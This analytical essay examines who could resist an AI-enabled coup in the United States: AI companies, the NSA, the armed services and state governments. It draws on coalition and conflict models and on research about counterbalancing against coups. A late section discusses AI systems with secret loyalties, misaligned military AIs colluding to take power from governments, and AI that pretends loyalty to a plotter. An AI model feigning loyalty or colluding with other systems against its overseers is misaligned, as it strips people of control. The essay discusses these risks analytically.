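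The companies had good reason to cooperate, since a responsible company would want to keep a dangerous method secret while banks and hospitals changed their encryption, whoever was president. Their cooperation is therefore little evidence of how they would respond to an obviously illegal order. But a president preparing a coup would probably make requests that sounded much like this one, citing secrecy and national security, and the companies would have to recognize the difference.

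A discovery in China would do little to help an American company resist a coup, because the NSA could lose its advantage over China and still keep it over every other organisation in the United States. The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the NSA's plan will fail because foreign companies will do the research that American ones can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he told Reuters. The American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and eventually gave up. One of Geo News' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind.

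### Security agencies

Security agencies have legal powers that no company has: with the right authority, they can intercept a plotter's calls and break into computers, and the FBI can make arrests. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test the best models for dangerous behaviour. It already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If a company chief had built a secret loyalty into a model, the NSA would be the part of government most likely to find it.

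The agency would be much less useful against a president. It is part of the Defense Department, and the director of national intelligence, a presidential appointee, also oversees it. Trump dismissed its head, General Timothy Haugh, in April 2025 without a public explanation. An agency chief with evidence of a coup could take it to the intelligence committees in Congress, but might have only hours before a replacement arrived. Secrecy also makes it difficult for lower-ranking officers to resist, since most see only their own part of an operation.

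In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview while leaders of its parent department insisted that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk. This might look like evidence that the agency can defy its superiors. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 organisations because it could attack computer systems. It was unclear how the NSA was using it, but others with access mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

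However, the White House was discussing terms with Anthropic to get several agencies access to the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. An administration official said there was progress with the White House but not with the Pentagon, and that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's tools. The NSA was on one side of an argument within the president's administration about which software to buy. When the White House later limited use of Mythos 5, parts of the NSA lost access.

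An obedient agency would have wanted the best tool almost as much as an agency willing to defy the president. Suppose a defiant agency had a 90 per cent chance of seeking Mythos, and an obedient agency that the president had not forbidden to use it had an 80 per cent chance. If someone initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the NSA would defy a president, learning that it had sought Mythos should raise their estimate to only about 22 per cent. Keeping a model after the president told it to stop, or reporting an illegal presidential order to Congress, would be much better evidence that the agency would defy a president.

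### Military services

The Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force fight under a shared chain of command, so they are not five separate holders of armed force. Since a reform in 1986, orders for operations have gone from the president to the defence secretary and then to joint commanders, who lead people from several services. The service chiefs recruit, train and equip the forces but do not command them in operations. A president can therefore reach all five services with one order, and the only resistance would come from officers who refused it.

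The separation is more useful against a rebel general or a company chief, who can't lawfully give orders to everyone. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. It recommends that armies buy their AI from several suppliers and that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup.

Buying from several suppliers can make a plotter less likely to control every armed service but more likely to control at least one. Suppose three services use the same supplier's AI and a plotter has a 10 per cent chance of taking control of it, and so of all three services. If each service has its own supplier, and the plotter has a separate 10 per cent chance with each, the chance of controlling all three falls to 0.1 per cent, but the chance of controlling at least one rises to 27 per cent. If a few battalions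 can be enough to seize power, separate suppliers help only if the other two services are ready to intervene. They would need to learn quickly that one force had gone over to the plotter, and have commanders who were willing to act without waiting for orders from Washington.

A shared weakness can also undo most of the benefit of having separate systems. If a plotter has a 5 per cent chance of taking over all three systems through something they have in common, the chance of controlling all three rises to about 5.1 per cent, some fifty times higher than without the shared weakness. Pentagon staff reach Google's, xAI's and OpenAI's models through the same portal. Systems from different companies may also run on the same cloud, accept the same passwords or install the same security updates. In 2020, spies used an update from one supplier, SolarWinds, to reach government departments with different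 missions and chiefs.

### Regional governments and the National Guard

American states have more physical force than most regions of other countries. The National Guard, a part-time force of about 430,000 people, normally answers to the governors, although the federal government pays for most of its equipment and training. The president can take units into federal service, and they then answer to the president. Section 12406 of the military code allows this during a foreign invasion, during a rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The Insurrection Act also gives the president broader authority to do so.

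In June 2025 Trump used section 12406 to take control of 4,000 members of the California Guard after protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids. OPB (2025) reported that this was the first time in 60 years that a president had called up a state's Guard over its governor's objections. Lyndon Johnson did so in 1965 to protect civil rights marchers in Alabama.

A chronology from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) shows that the troops deployed on 8 June, California sued on 9 June and a judge ruled against the president on 12 June. An appeals court then suspended the ruling, and the deployment continued. Most of the troops went home over the summer, but the federal government kept about 300, so California lost part of its force. The federal government later sent some of them to Oregon, against that state's wishes, after a judge there had stopped it from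 taking over Oregon's own Guard, according to JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025).

Illinois resisted more successfully. On 4 October Trump called up 300 members of its Guard, and the next day he sent Guard members from Texas to Chicago. A judge barred the deployment within a week, and on 23 December the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three to lift the ban.

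The reasoning in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025) depends on what "regular forces" means. The government said the phrase meant civilian officers such as immigration agents. The majority thought it probably meant the professional military, which would mean a president can call up the Guard only when unable to enforce the law with the army. That condition probably applies only where the army could legally enforce the law, which the Posse Comitatus Act usually forbids. The government also claimed a separate constitutional power to use troops to protect federal staff and buildings, but said such protection didn't count as executing the laws. The majority replied that it was then hard to see how a law about executing the laws could authorise that protection.

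Trump withdrew the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland after the ruling, but promised to return, perhaps in a "much different and stronger form". The Court's decision was preliminary and did not deal with the Insurrection Act. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, warned that the ruling could lead presidents to use regular soldiers more often. Just Security's *Trump v. Illinois* argues that using them would be awkward for the administration, which had told the Court that regular soldiers were badly suited to the work and might provoke stronger resistance. That awkwardness would matter much less to a president who planned to ignore the courts than to one who expected to be back before them.

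The Los Angeles ruling took much longer. On 23 October 2026 the appeals court ruled that the original takeover was probably illegal. It rejected the claim of a rebellion as outside any "range of honest judgment", as quoted by the California governor's office in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026). Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, considers the decision important for future cases but says it had little immediate effect because the deployment had ended months earlier. Both states had good legal arguments, but Illinois kept federal troops off its streets because the courts left its early order in place, while California had to wait until December.

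Automation would make a state's loss of its Guard more complete. Guard members in federal service still live in the state and may balk at an order to act against their neighbours. In the Illinois case, the government itself cited the Guard's local knowledge and community ties as reasons to prefer it to the army. Drones have no such ties and would carry out the president's orders as soon as control was transferred, unless their makers had built in a check that the transfer was lawful.

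Governors would still have some force that the president can't take over. States, counties and cities employ more than 700,000 police officers, though most answer to mayors and sheriffs. About twenty states also have a volunteer defence force that federal law bars the president from calling up. These forces mostly help after floods and fires, and none could fight the army. But they could guard a state capitol, a television station or a data centre for a few days, which might show others that the plotter hadn't yet won.

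### What states could do with AI

Some states are buying their own computing power. New York pays for much of Empire AI, a computing centre that it shares with universities. Its first machine had roughly a hundred Nvidia H100 chips. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, those chips would need about 80 years to do the 10<sup>26</sup> operations of a large training run. New York has since paid for bigger machines. California is still planning its own public cluster, CalCompute.

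Running a model takes far less equipment than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so a hundred of them could run six copies, each serving many people at once. A governor could use a good open-weight model without anyone's permission to check the state's networks for intruders or sort through evidence of what federal forces were doing. The model would be some months behind the best closed models, and further behind the ones AI companies use internally.

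State laws may help more than state computers. In September 2025 California passed a law that required large AI developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also protected employees who report dangers. These rules give the state government some chance of learning that a company has an unusually powerful model.

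The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state regulation of AI from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws he considered too burdensome. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. In the order, Trump also said the national law he wanted from Congress should let states decide on their own computing infrastructure and use of AI.

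French regions have far fewer ways to resist. Their elected councils run regional trains and maintain secondary schools, but they can't pass laws of their own and have no soldiers or police. The national police and the gendarmerie answer to the interior minister, and the central government appoints a prefect to represent the state in each region. Some towns have municipal police with limited powers. A French president who tried to rule alone would not need to take over any regional force. A region with an excellent AI system could publish what it discovered, but it would have no force of its own to act on it.

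### Who has AI, force and independence together

The table treats a president and a company chief as separate threats.

| Holder | Capable AI | Force | Independent of a president? | Independent of an AI company's chief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | The best | None | Partly, through private customers and the courts | Yes, if the chief runs a competitor |
| Security agencies | Borrowed | Some, mostly cyber | Hardly | Yes, unless they depend on the chief's models |
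| Military services | Borrowed | Nearly all | Only if officers refuse orders | Yes, unless they depend on the chief's models |
| American states | Open-weight or rented | Police, and the Guard until the president takes it | Mostly, with their own elections and taxes | Mostly |

The federal government has everything it needs to resist a company chief as long as it can run another company's AI. It would be in the worst position if it discovered a plot while most of its systems ran on the plotter's models, because it would have to choose between trusting those systems and switching them off during a crisis.

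No single holder has all three against a president. The states are the most independent, but they have the weakest AI, and a president could take control of their Guard with one order. A state and a company could each supply what the other lacks. California seems the natural place for this because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there, but much of their computing power is in other states. One of OpenAI's largest sites is at Abilene in Texas, whose governor approved the use of the Texas Guard in Chicago.

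## Whether the weaker holders would combine against the strongest

Weaker holders might combine in ways other than an alliance between a state and a company. Three trailing companies, for example, might together match a leader that none of them could match alone. But an ally can become the next threat, and the strongest party can try to buy off anyone who hesitates. The weaker holders may therefore fail to join forces, though people who expect rivals to check one another often assume they would. Economists have built formal models of how coalitions form and of the fighting that follows. The models are simple, but they can be used to predict when the weaker side would combine.

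### When a coalition can hold together

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models who ends up ruling when no institution can enforce promises. Each member of a group has a fixed amount of power, which everyone knows. Any members who together have more than half of the group's power can eliminate the rest. Elimination is permanent, and the losers' power disappears with them. Everyone wants to survive and to have as large a share of the survivors' power as possible. Everyone looks ahead, because the survivors of one purge can start another. The model rules out exact ties in power.

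Under these conditions, a coalition lasts only if no smaller group inside it could eliminate the other members and then last. If several coalitions could win and would last, the one with the least total power rules, because its members get larger shares in it than they would in the others.

In a group of three members with powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two have a majority and could eliminate the third. The stronger of the two would then have a majority and would eliminate the weaker. For example, if the two weakest members eliminated the strongest, the member with power 4 would then eliminate the member with power 3. The weaker member of every possible pair can foresee this and refuses to join, so all three survive.

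Now add Ten, a member with a power of 10. Three, Four and Five together hold 12 of the total power of 22, and their coalition would be stable without Ten, so they eliminate it. Ten can't save itself by recruiting one or two of them, because it is stronger than any two combined and could then eliminate its partners and rule alone. If the powers are instead 3, 4 and 8, the strongest member has more power than the other two combined and rules alone from the start.

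A small gain in power can therefore reverse the leader's fate. Against Three, Four and Five, a leader with a power of 11.9 loses everything, while one with 12.1 rules alone. A leader is in most danger just before it becomes unbeatable, so it has good reason to hide its strength.

A larger coalition doesn't always make its members safer. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when members have nearly equal power, a coalition can last only if its size is 1, 3, 7, 15 or a later number in that series, where each number is double the previous one plus one. A coalition of three is stable, but if a fourth member joins, three of the four can eliminate the other and form a stable coalition again. A coalition of five or six would also shrink to three.

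An advantage for defenders can also upset the balance. Suppose eliminating someone takes more than 58 per cent of the total power instead of more than half. Three and Four have just enough to remove Five, since 7 is 58.3 per cent of 12. Four then has only 57.1 per cent of what remains, too little to remove Three. The two weaker members can therefore trust each other, so they remove the strongest. At 60 per cent, Three and Four no longer have enough, but Four and Five can safely remove Three. All three survive again only when the requirement reaches 75 per cent, because no pair can then remove anyone. A small improvement in defence could therefore help the weaker members combine against the strongest, or help the stronger ones remove the weakest.

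### How a short lead changes the balance

Acemoglu and colleagues were not writing about AI, so this example is only an illustration. Suppose each holder's power is proportional to its effective compute, and a leader faces *n* equal rivals, all *L* years behind. If effective compute grows *G*-fold a year, the leader has *G*<sup>*L*</sup> times as much as each rival. It is more powerful than all of them combined when *G*<sup>*L*</sup> is greater than *n*, or when *G* is greater than *n*<sup>1/*L*</sup>. The table shows the yearly growth this would require.

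| Lead | Against two rivals | Against three rivals | Against four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | More than 4,096-fold | More than 531,441-fold | More than 16.8 million-fold |
| Three months | More than 16-fold | More than 81-fold | More than 256-fold |
| Six months | More than 4-fold | More than 9-fold | More than 16-fold |

At tenfold growth a year, a company three months ahead has 1.8 times the effective compute of each rival. Two rivals together have more than the leader, but they would not remove it, because the slightly stronger of the two would then dominate the other, so all three survive. If the pace of progress doubled, the same lead would give the company 3.2 times the effective compute of each rival, and it could overcome three rivals at once.

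This result is less alarming than METR's rough estimate of about a doubling for Anthropic might make it seem, because it depends heavily on the assumption that power is proportional to effective compute, which is clearly wrong today. According to the table, a leader six months ahead could defeat three rivals even at tenfold growth a year. OpenAI had roughly that lead after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but it could not have overpowered anyone. If power grew only with the square root of effective compute, a leader three months ahead would need growth of more than 256-fold a year to outweigh two rivals and more than 6,561-fold to outweigh three.

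The model also represents power by a single number. AI companies with a combined score of 12 would not beat a government with a score of 10 if the government had all the soldiers. The model makes more sense for organisations with similar resources, such as rival AI companies, or for a late stage when AI runs most of the weapons.

The assumption that power stays fixed is also a poor one for AI developers. Suppose Five is improving quickly and will have a power of 8 next year, more than Three and Four combined. Three and Four could stop it together now, but Four would then rule Three. Since Three faces domination by Four this year or by Five next year, it has little reason to take risks for the alliance and may stay out, even though Four cannot stop Five alone.

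The winners can use a defeated company's chips and model weights, so its power does not disappear. If Three, Four and Five removed Ten and Five took all of Ten's data centres, Five would have 15 and could rule alone. Three and Four would want to settle who got the data centres before they helped, but they could not make Five keep its word. They might agree to a joint attack only if it destroyed the data centres or someone outside the alliance took charge of them.

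### How decisive a small advantage is

Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the stronger side always wins. The economist Jack Hirshleifer instead treated whether it does as depending on the kind of conflict. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) defines anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. The book version (Hirshleifer 2009) gives examples that include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago and male elephant seals fighting over females. AI companies normally have courts and police above them. They would be in anarchy if a would-be sole ruler had captured the courts and police, or if nobody knew whose orders the police would follow.

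Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, sets out the formula for such a contest. If one side commits forces *C*<sub>1</sub> and the other commits *C*<sub>2</sub>, the first side's share is

*p*<sub>1</sub> = *C*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> / (*C*<sub>1</sub><sup>*m*</sup> + *C*<sub>2</sub><sup>*m*</sup>)

A side's share can be its chance of winning everything or the fraction of the prize it takes. The exponent *m* is the *decisiveness* of the conflict, meaning how much an advantage in force improves a side's result.

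| Decisiveness | Stronger side's share with a 2:1 advantage | With a 4:1 advantage |
|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| *m* = 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| *m* = 3 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

As *m* grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win. Acemoglu and colleagues assume this certainty, and Hirshleifer notes that it is also built into Frederick Lanchester's equations, the best-known equations of military combat.

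High decisiveness destroys a balance because the winner of one round is stronger in the next. Suppose two sides fight over the resources they fight with, such as chips, and both always commit the same fraction of what they have. Each round raises the ratio between their resources to the power *m*, which measures decisiveness. If *m* is 0.5, an advantage of 2:1 shrinks to 1.4:1 after one round and 1.2:1 after two. If *m* is 1, it stays at 2:1. If *m* is 3, it grows to 8:1 after one round and 512:1 after two. Hirshleifer (2000) therefore expects a single dominant power in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low.

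The 1995 article adds that anarchy can last only if everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. For an AI company, that minimum includes the cost of staying near the frontier. A company that spends heavily to guard against a rival could fall below that minimum without losing a fight.

Decisiveness also determines how much the weaker holders gain by combining. Suppose again that force is proportional to effective compute, and that the leader has 1.8 times as much as each of two rivals. If *m* is 3 and all three fight separately, the leader has a 74 per cent chance of winning, which falls to 41 per cent if the rivals combine into a single force. If *m* is 1, the leader's chance is 47 per cent either way. Combining therefore helps most in decisive conflicts, where the leader would otherwise be most likely to win. But the rivals would have to fight as one force, which organisations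 with separate networks and chains of command would find difficult during a crisis.

A coup is probably very decisive, because soldiers and officials tend to join the side they expect to win. A cyber-attack that disables all of a rival's data centres would also be very decisive. Lawsuits, elections and competition for customers are much less decisive, because the loser usually survives to try again. A country with several holders of AI might therefore be stable for years while they compete through markets and courts, then become unstable within days if they turned to force.

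### Fighting harder and giving up

A poorer side can partly make up for its weakness by putting a larger share of its resources into the fight. Hirshleifer called this the paradox of power. Caruso's *An Introduction to the Economics of Conflict* explains it with a model in which two sides each divide their resources between producing goods and fighting over the combined output. The model sets *m* equal to 1, which means each side's share of the output equals its share of the total spent on fighting. As long as neither side has more than three times the other's resources, both choose to spend the same amount on fighting and end up with equal incomes.

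Suppose one side has 100 units of resources and the other has 50. Each puts 37.5 into fighting, three-quarters of what the poorer side has. They use the remaining 75 for production, and each takes 37.5 of the output. If the richer side has more than three times as much, the poorer side puts everything into fighting and still takes less, though the gap in what they take is smaller than the gap in their resources.

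An AI company that trails the leader could similarly put most of its computing power into defending itself and exposing the leader's plans, while the leader was still using much of its own to serve customers or do research. This is an advantage for rivals, but the calculation assumes that the two sides share what they produce, and the loser of a coup may get nothing. A leader three months ahead would also pass the 3:1 limit if effective compute grew more than 81-fold a year.

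In the formula that uses the ratio of forces, a side that commits nothing loses everything, so it always pays to fight at least a little. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic, since countries do sometimes surrender without resisting. He proposed a second formula that depends on the difference between the forces:

*p*<sub>1</sub> = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*k*(*C*<sub>2</sub> − *C*<sub>1</sub>)</sup>)

In this formula, *k* measures decisiveness, and a side that does not fight need not lose everything. Hirshleifer expected it to fit conflicts where there are places to hide, information is poor and the winner is tired or distracted. A country just after a coup fits that description well.

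In his example, one side values the prize at 400, the other at 100, and *k* is 0.04. The side that values it more commits about 66 units, and the other gives up without a fight, keeping a share of about 7 per cent. If both value the prize at 100, neither fights and they split it equally. The two sides' resources are equally effective in both cases, so the side that gives up does so only because the two value the prize differently.

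A would-be sole ruler could gain a lifetime of unchecked power by winning. The head of a rival AI company might expect to keep the company, most of its customers and a large fortune under the new ruler, and so would have much less reason to fight, even with AI as good as the ruler's. Elected officials who would lose their offices, or people who expect to go to prison, have more reason to resist but usually have weaker AI.

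Weaker rivals may also give up long before any crisis. *The Economics of Power Consolidation* (Papazyan, 2025) models a society whose members build up power over generations to improve their chances in conflicts over resources. Closely matched opponents push one another to keep building, but when the gap is wide, the weaker side loses the incentive to catch up and the stronger to pull further ahead. In small societies, the pressure between equals can keep power evenly spread. In large enough ones, equality is always unstable, and only concentrated oligarchies and strong dictatorships are stable.

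Papazyan writes about whole societies, and three or four AI companies might count as a small one, where equality could last. The point that those who fall behind become discouraged is easier to apply to AI. A company's investors might stop paying for frontier models once they thought it could no longer catch the leader. The company might go on selling useful products for years, but it would no longer be an ally that could help against a coup.

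### Waiting for someone else to act

In both models, each holder gets something for itself by winning. In practice, a coup's failure would benefit everyone who dislikes the would-be ruler, including those who did nothing to stop it. Each holder therefore has a reason to free-ride, waiting for another to take the risk.

Suppose any one of several companies could stop a coup by exposing it. Each would gain if the coup failed, but a company that exposed it would lose a quarter of that gain. Each must decide without knowing what the others will do. In the standard solution to this game, each company acts just often enough that the others do equally well by acting or waiting. The chance that nobody acts is about 6 per cent with two companies, 12.5 per cent with three and about 18 per cent with five. Adding companies makes the country slightly less safe because each one relies more on the others.

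The difficulty is different if no company can succeed alone. If a company would lose three times as much by resisting with too few allies as it would gain from success, it should resist only when it is more than 75 per cent sure of getting enough help. If it needs one ally and thinks that ally is 80 per cent likely to join, it should go ahead. If it needs two, and they decide independently, the chance that both join is only 64 per cent, and it should stay out. All three companies might therefore do nothing even if they would all prefer to resist together.

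Each weaker holder may be unsure whether the others would join it against the would-be ruler, just as soldiers are unsure of one another during a coup. A believable public commitment by one large holder could solve this problem, since the others would have one fewer ally to doubt. But the first holder to speak out would be the would-be ruler's first target. A company with customers and data centres abroad might take that risk more easily than one that operates only inside the country.

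### Buying off an ally

A leader who faces a coalition rarely needs to buy off every member. Suppose the leader has a power of 1.8 and faces three rivals with a power of 1 each. Together the rivals outweigh the leader by 3 to 1.8. If one changes sides, the leader's side is ahead by 2.8 to 2. If each rival would lose $10 billion under the leader's rule, stopping the leader is worth $30 billion to them together, but the leader has to offer only one of them a little more than $10 billion. The other two could offer the third more to stay, but each would prefer the other to pay.

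In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, distrust is an important defence against bribery. Ten can't recruit Five with any promise, because Five knows that Ten would eliminate it afterwards. The chief of an AI company should be equally doubtful about promises from someone who is about to free themselves from the courts. No judge could make a sole ruler honour a contract, and a ruler with loyal AI might soon not need human partners.

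A bribe is harder to refuse if the leader delivers it before the coup, which is possible with money, chips and a pardon. A company may also help without knowing it is taking sides, because the leader can present each request as an ordinary contract. When OpenAI replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon within hours, it had no reason to think it was helping anyone seize power. A would-be sole ruler could use similar contracts to separate the companies one at a time.

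Rivals have the same trouble trusting each other. Two companies might agree that each will cut off its services to a president who defies the Supreme Court, but the first to break the agreement could win the other's government contracts. Working courts could enforce the agreement, but they could also enforce a leader's promise to reward a defector. Rivals gain more from enforcement if the law recognises agreements to resist an illegal seizure of power but not payments for taking part in the seizure.

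### Not knowing who leads

Both models assume that everyone knows how strong everyone else is. AI companies know much less than that about one another's unreleased AI systems. If three companies disagree about which of them is ahead, they will disagree about which one to combine against. Each may suspect that a proposed alliance is an attempt to weaken it while the real leader goes unopposed.

Rivals who underestimate a leader may attack when it is already too strong for them to stop. Suppose two rivals believe that a leader has 1.8 times the power of each of them. If *m* is 3 and they fight as one force, they expect to win 59 per cent of the time. If the leader secretly has 3.2 times the power of each, their real chance is 20 per cent. A leader can also exaggerate its strength and persuade rivals to give up a fight that they would probably have won.

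Uncertainty is more helpful before a crisis. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support protections against coups while they don't know who would benefit from one. A company chief who might end up second should want rules that protect whoever comes second, but loses that reason once their company is clearly ahead. Holders therefore have the best chance of agreeing to help one another while the race is close, although an agreement also seems least urgent then.

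### When the AI systems don't serve their owners

Counting each holder's power makes sense only if its AI will do what the holder wants. If Three, Four and Five combine against Ten, they outweigh it 12 to 10. But if Three's AI is secretly loyal to Ten, the alliance is actually outweighed 13 to 9, and Three's human leaders may not know it. Forethought points out that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems, so successfully inserting a secret loyalty once could affect most of what a holder owns.

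Rival companies could also share a hidden weakness, as the armed services could. They might adapt the same freely downloadable model, train on text that another company's model wrote, or use the same security software. Combining could make this worse, because allies would have to connect their networks and share tools and information to fight as a single force, which would give a compromised system access to the others.

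Even a rumour that one member's AI had a secret loyalty could break up an alliance, because each member would have to decide whether to give its partners' AI access to its own systems. The leader would have a strong reason to spread such a rumour, true or not. Allies could reduce the problem by testing one another's models in advance, but they would have to reveal some of the secrets that keep them competitive.

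Misaligned AI, which pursues goals that its makers did not intend, creates a different danger. Cotra suggests that if the systems running the American and Chinese armed forces were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to take power from both governments, even if their goals differed. She cites the "AI 2027" scenario, in which this happens. She expects different countries' military systems to be trained in broadly similar ways, which could give all of them incentives to undermine human control.

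Rival holders inside one country might be even more exposed, because their AI systems would have more in common and more opportunities to communicate. The companies could watch one another closely and still miss a coalition among their own systems. In the Acemoglu model's terms, the AI systems would then be the members of the coalition, and they would eliminate the human owners.

Misaligned systems with different goals would face some of the same difficulties as human plotters. Each would have to find out whether the others were willing to cooperate, without alerting their owners, and then trust them not to take everything afterwards. AI systems might manage this better than people if they could inspect one another's weights or predict how a similarly trained system would behave. But they might do worse because their owners can copy them, test them on invented situations and compare the results.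 Cotra presents cooperation between them as a possibility, and it would require systems far more capable and more widely trusted with weapons than today's.

A would-be sole ruler could make the same mistake. Forethought warns that someone might stage a coup with AI that only pretended to be loyal. The coup might succeed at first, but the AI systems could then take power for themselves.

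## What happened when states had rival armed forces

Rival holders of advanced AI have never fought over a country, so the closest evidence comes from countries with more than one armed force. Many rulers keep several on purpose, a practice political scientists call *counterbalancing*. The political scientist Erica De Bruin explains in a 2020 Hamilton College interview, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, that the ruler usually builds a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia alongside the regular army. This force answers to the ruler or the interior ministry instead of the generals, and has enough access to the centres of power to intercept a coup.

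### How three regimes protected themselves from their armies

Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. Syria alone had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad took power there in November 1970 and was still ruling when *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) examined how he, Saddam Hussein in Iraq and the Saudi royal family had stayed in power so long.

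All three regimes gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of their own sect. They built a second army alongside the regular one, and set up several security agencies that watched the regular army and one another and reported separately to the leadership. They also trained their regular officers well as a precaution. Skilled officers planning a coup know how much force they would need to beat the second army, so they try to recruit more units, and every extra conversation gives the security agencies another chance to catch them.

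The second army has to be able to fight whatever disloyal troops are near the capital, which takes heavy weapons, nearby bases and a commander outside the defence ministry. It doesn't have to be as large as the regular army or able to win a civil war. The Saudi National Guard recruits from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder during a 1929 revolt, and its garrisons lie between the capital and the regular army. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's Republican Guard protected him from the army, and after the 1991 Gulf War he formed a Special Republican Guard to protect him from the Republican Guard as well.

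In June 1973, when Iraq had only one security agency, its chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly overthrew the government with a badly organised plot that had little political support. After that the regime kept several agencies with overlapping jobs.

Syria's rival forces confronted each other in 1984, after Asad fell seriously ill and came to suspect that his brother Rifaat wanted to replace him. Rifaat commanded the Defense Companies, four brigades that Asad had created to prevent coups and that had become the largest force in Damascus. On 26 February the Special Forces and the Republican Guard took up positions in the city, with part of an armoured division behind them. On 30 March Rifaat sent in his own men. During the standoff, the sheikhs of one religious community reportedly told their followers to leave the Defense Companies. Rifaat backed down after meeting his brother face to face.

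In May, Asad sent Rifaat to Moscow with other senior officers. The others eventually came home, while Rifaat went into comfortable exile in Geneva. Asad reduced the core of the defeated Defense Companies to a regular division on regular pay and moved some of their men into the forces that had opposed them. Those other forces had prevented a quick seizure of power, but the threat had come from a force Asad built to protect himself.

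### What the numbers say about coups

Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his cases can't show how often counterbalancing fails. De Bruin (2021), in *6+1 Questions*, criticizes many earlier studies for the same problem, which she tried to avoid. She used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, press reports and other sources to record the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years (1960 to 2010, according to De Bruin 2021, *Mapping coercive institutions*). The data cover who supervised, staffed, equipped and deployed each force, so she could identify the forces in a position to stop a coup. She then compared countries and years statistically and closely studied 16 coup attempts, 12 of which failed.

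De Bruin's clearest result, in *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), is that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other armed forces. She had given figures in a 2014 magazine article, which Strategic Study India (2014) republished. About 40 per cent of coups succeeded on average, and paramilitary counterweights halved the risk of a successful one. In countries with three or more overlapping forces, only 21 per cent of coups removed the leader, and only 14 per cent did where ethnic or party loyalty tied the extra forces to the regime.

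There are two likely explanations. Separate forces make it harder for plotters to coordinate, because commanders who rarely meet can't easily plan together. They also give some soldiers a reason to resist, since a new regime might disband a force that had served the old one. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, the 16 cases support the second explanation much more strongly. So a rival that would do just as well under the plotter's rule isn't a reliable check, even if it is separate from the plotter.

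Counterbalancing does not reduce the number of coup attempts. When a ruler creates a new rival force, an attempt becomes more likely in the following year, probably because regular soldiers resent losing money and status. The type of force seems to matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. But rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create a new force, and according to The Strategy Bridge, De Bruin could not rule out that this explains the higher risk.

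A ruler might accept more coup attempts in exchange for a better chance of surviving each one. If extra forces cut the plotters' chance of success from 40 to 21 per cent, the ruler is safer overall unless attempts become about 1.9 times as common. The country's interests differ from the ruler's, because even a failed coup can do great harm. De Bruin finds that few coup attempts lead to civil war, but that an armed counterweight makes this more likely. She contrasts the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup of 1963 with its 1965 coup, which turned into a civil war.

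Powell (2017) describes another way counterbalancing can lead to civil conflict. A leader who fears a coup may refuse to send the forces that guard the capital to fight rebels elsewhere, so Powell expects the risk of civil conflict to depend on how much the leader fears a coup.

Other researchers have measured counterbalancing differently and got different answers. Jin's *Coup-proofing* describes a 2012 study, also by Powell, that found no significant relationship between the number of organisations able to fight on the ground and coup attempts or their success. It also found that paramilitary forces reduced both, whereas De Bruin found no reduction in attempts. A third study found that the effect changes direction at the point where a country has two equally strong military organisations. The economist Jerg Gutmann, reviewing De Bruin's book, writes that his own research left him unimpressed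 by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. He would have liked to see how her results on coup success change with other measures.

Some of the disagreement may come from treating very different forces as the same. Matthews (2025) examined whether plotters captured the leader in 387 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Capture made success much more likely, and an independent presidential guard made capture much less likely. This supports the view that a rival force helps most when it protects a particular thing that plotters need, and that the total number of forces is a poorer guide to whether a coup will fail.

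### Wagner's mutiny in Russia

The Wagner Group, a private army led by the businessman Yevgeny Prigozhin, fought beside Russia's regular army in Ukraine. It depended heavily on the state. Vladimir Putin said the government had paid Wagner about 86 billion roubles, roughly $1 billion, in the year to May 2023.

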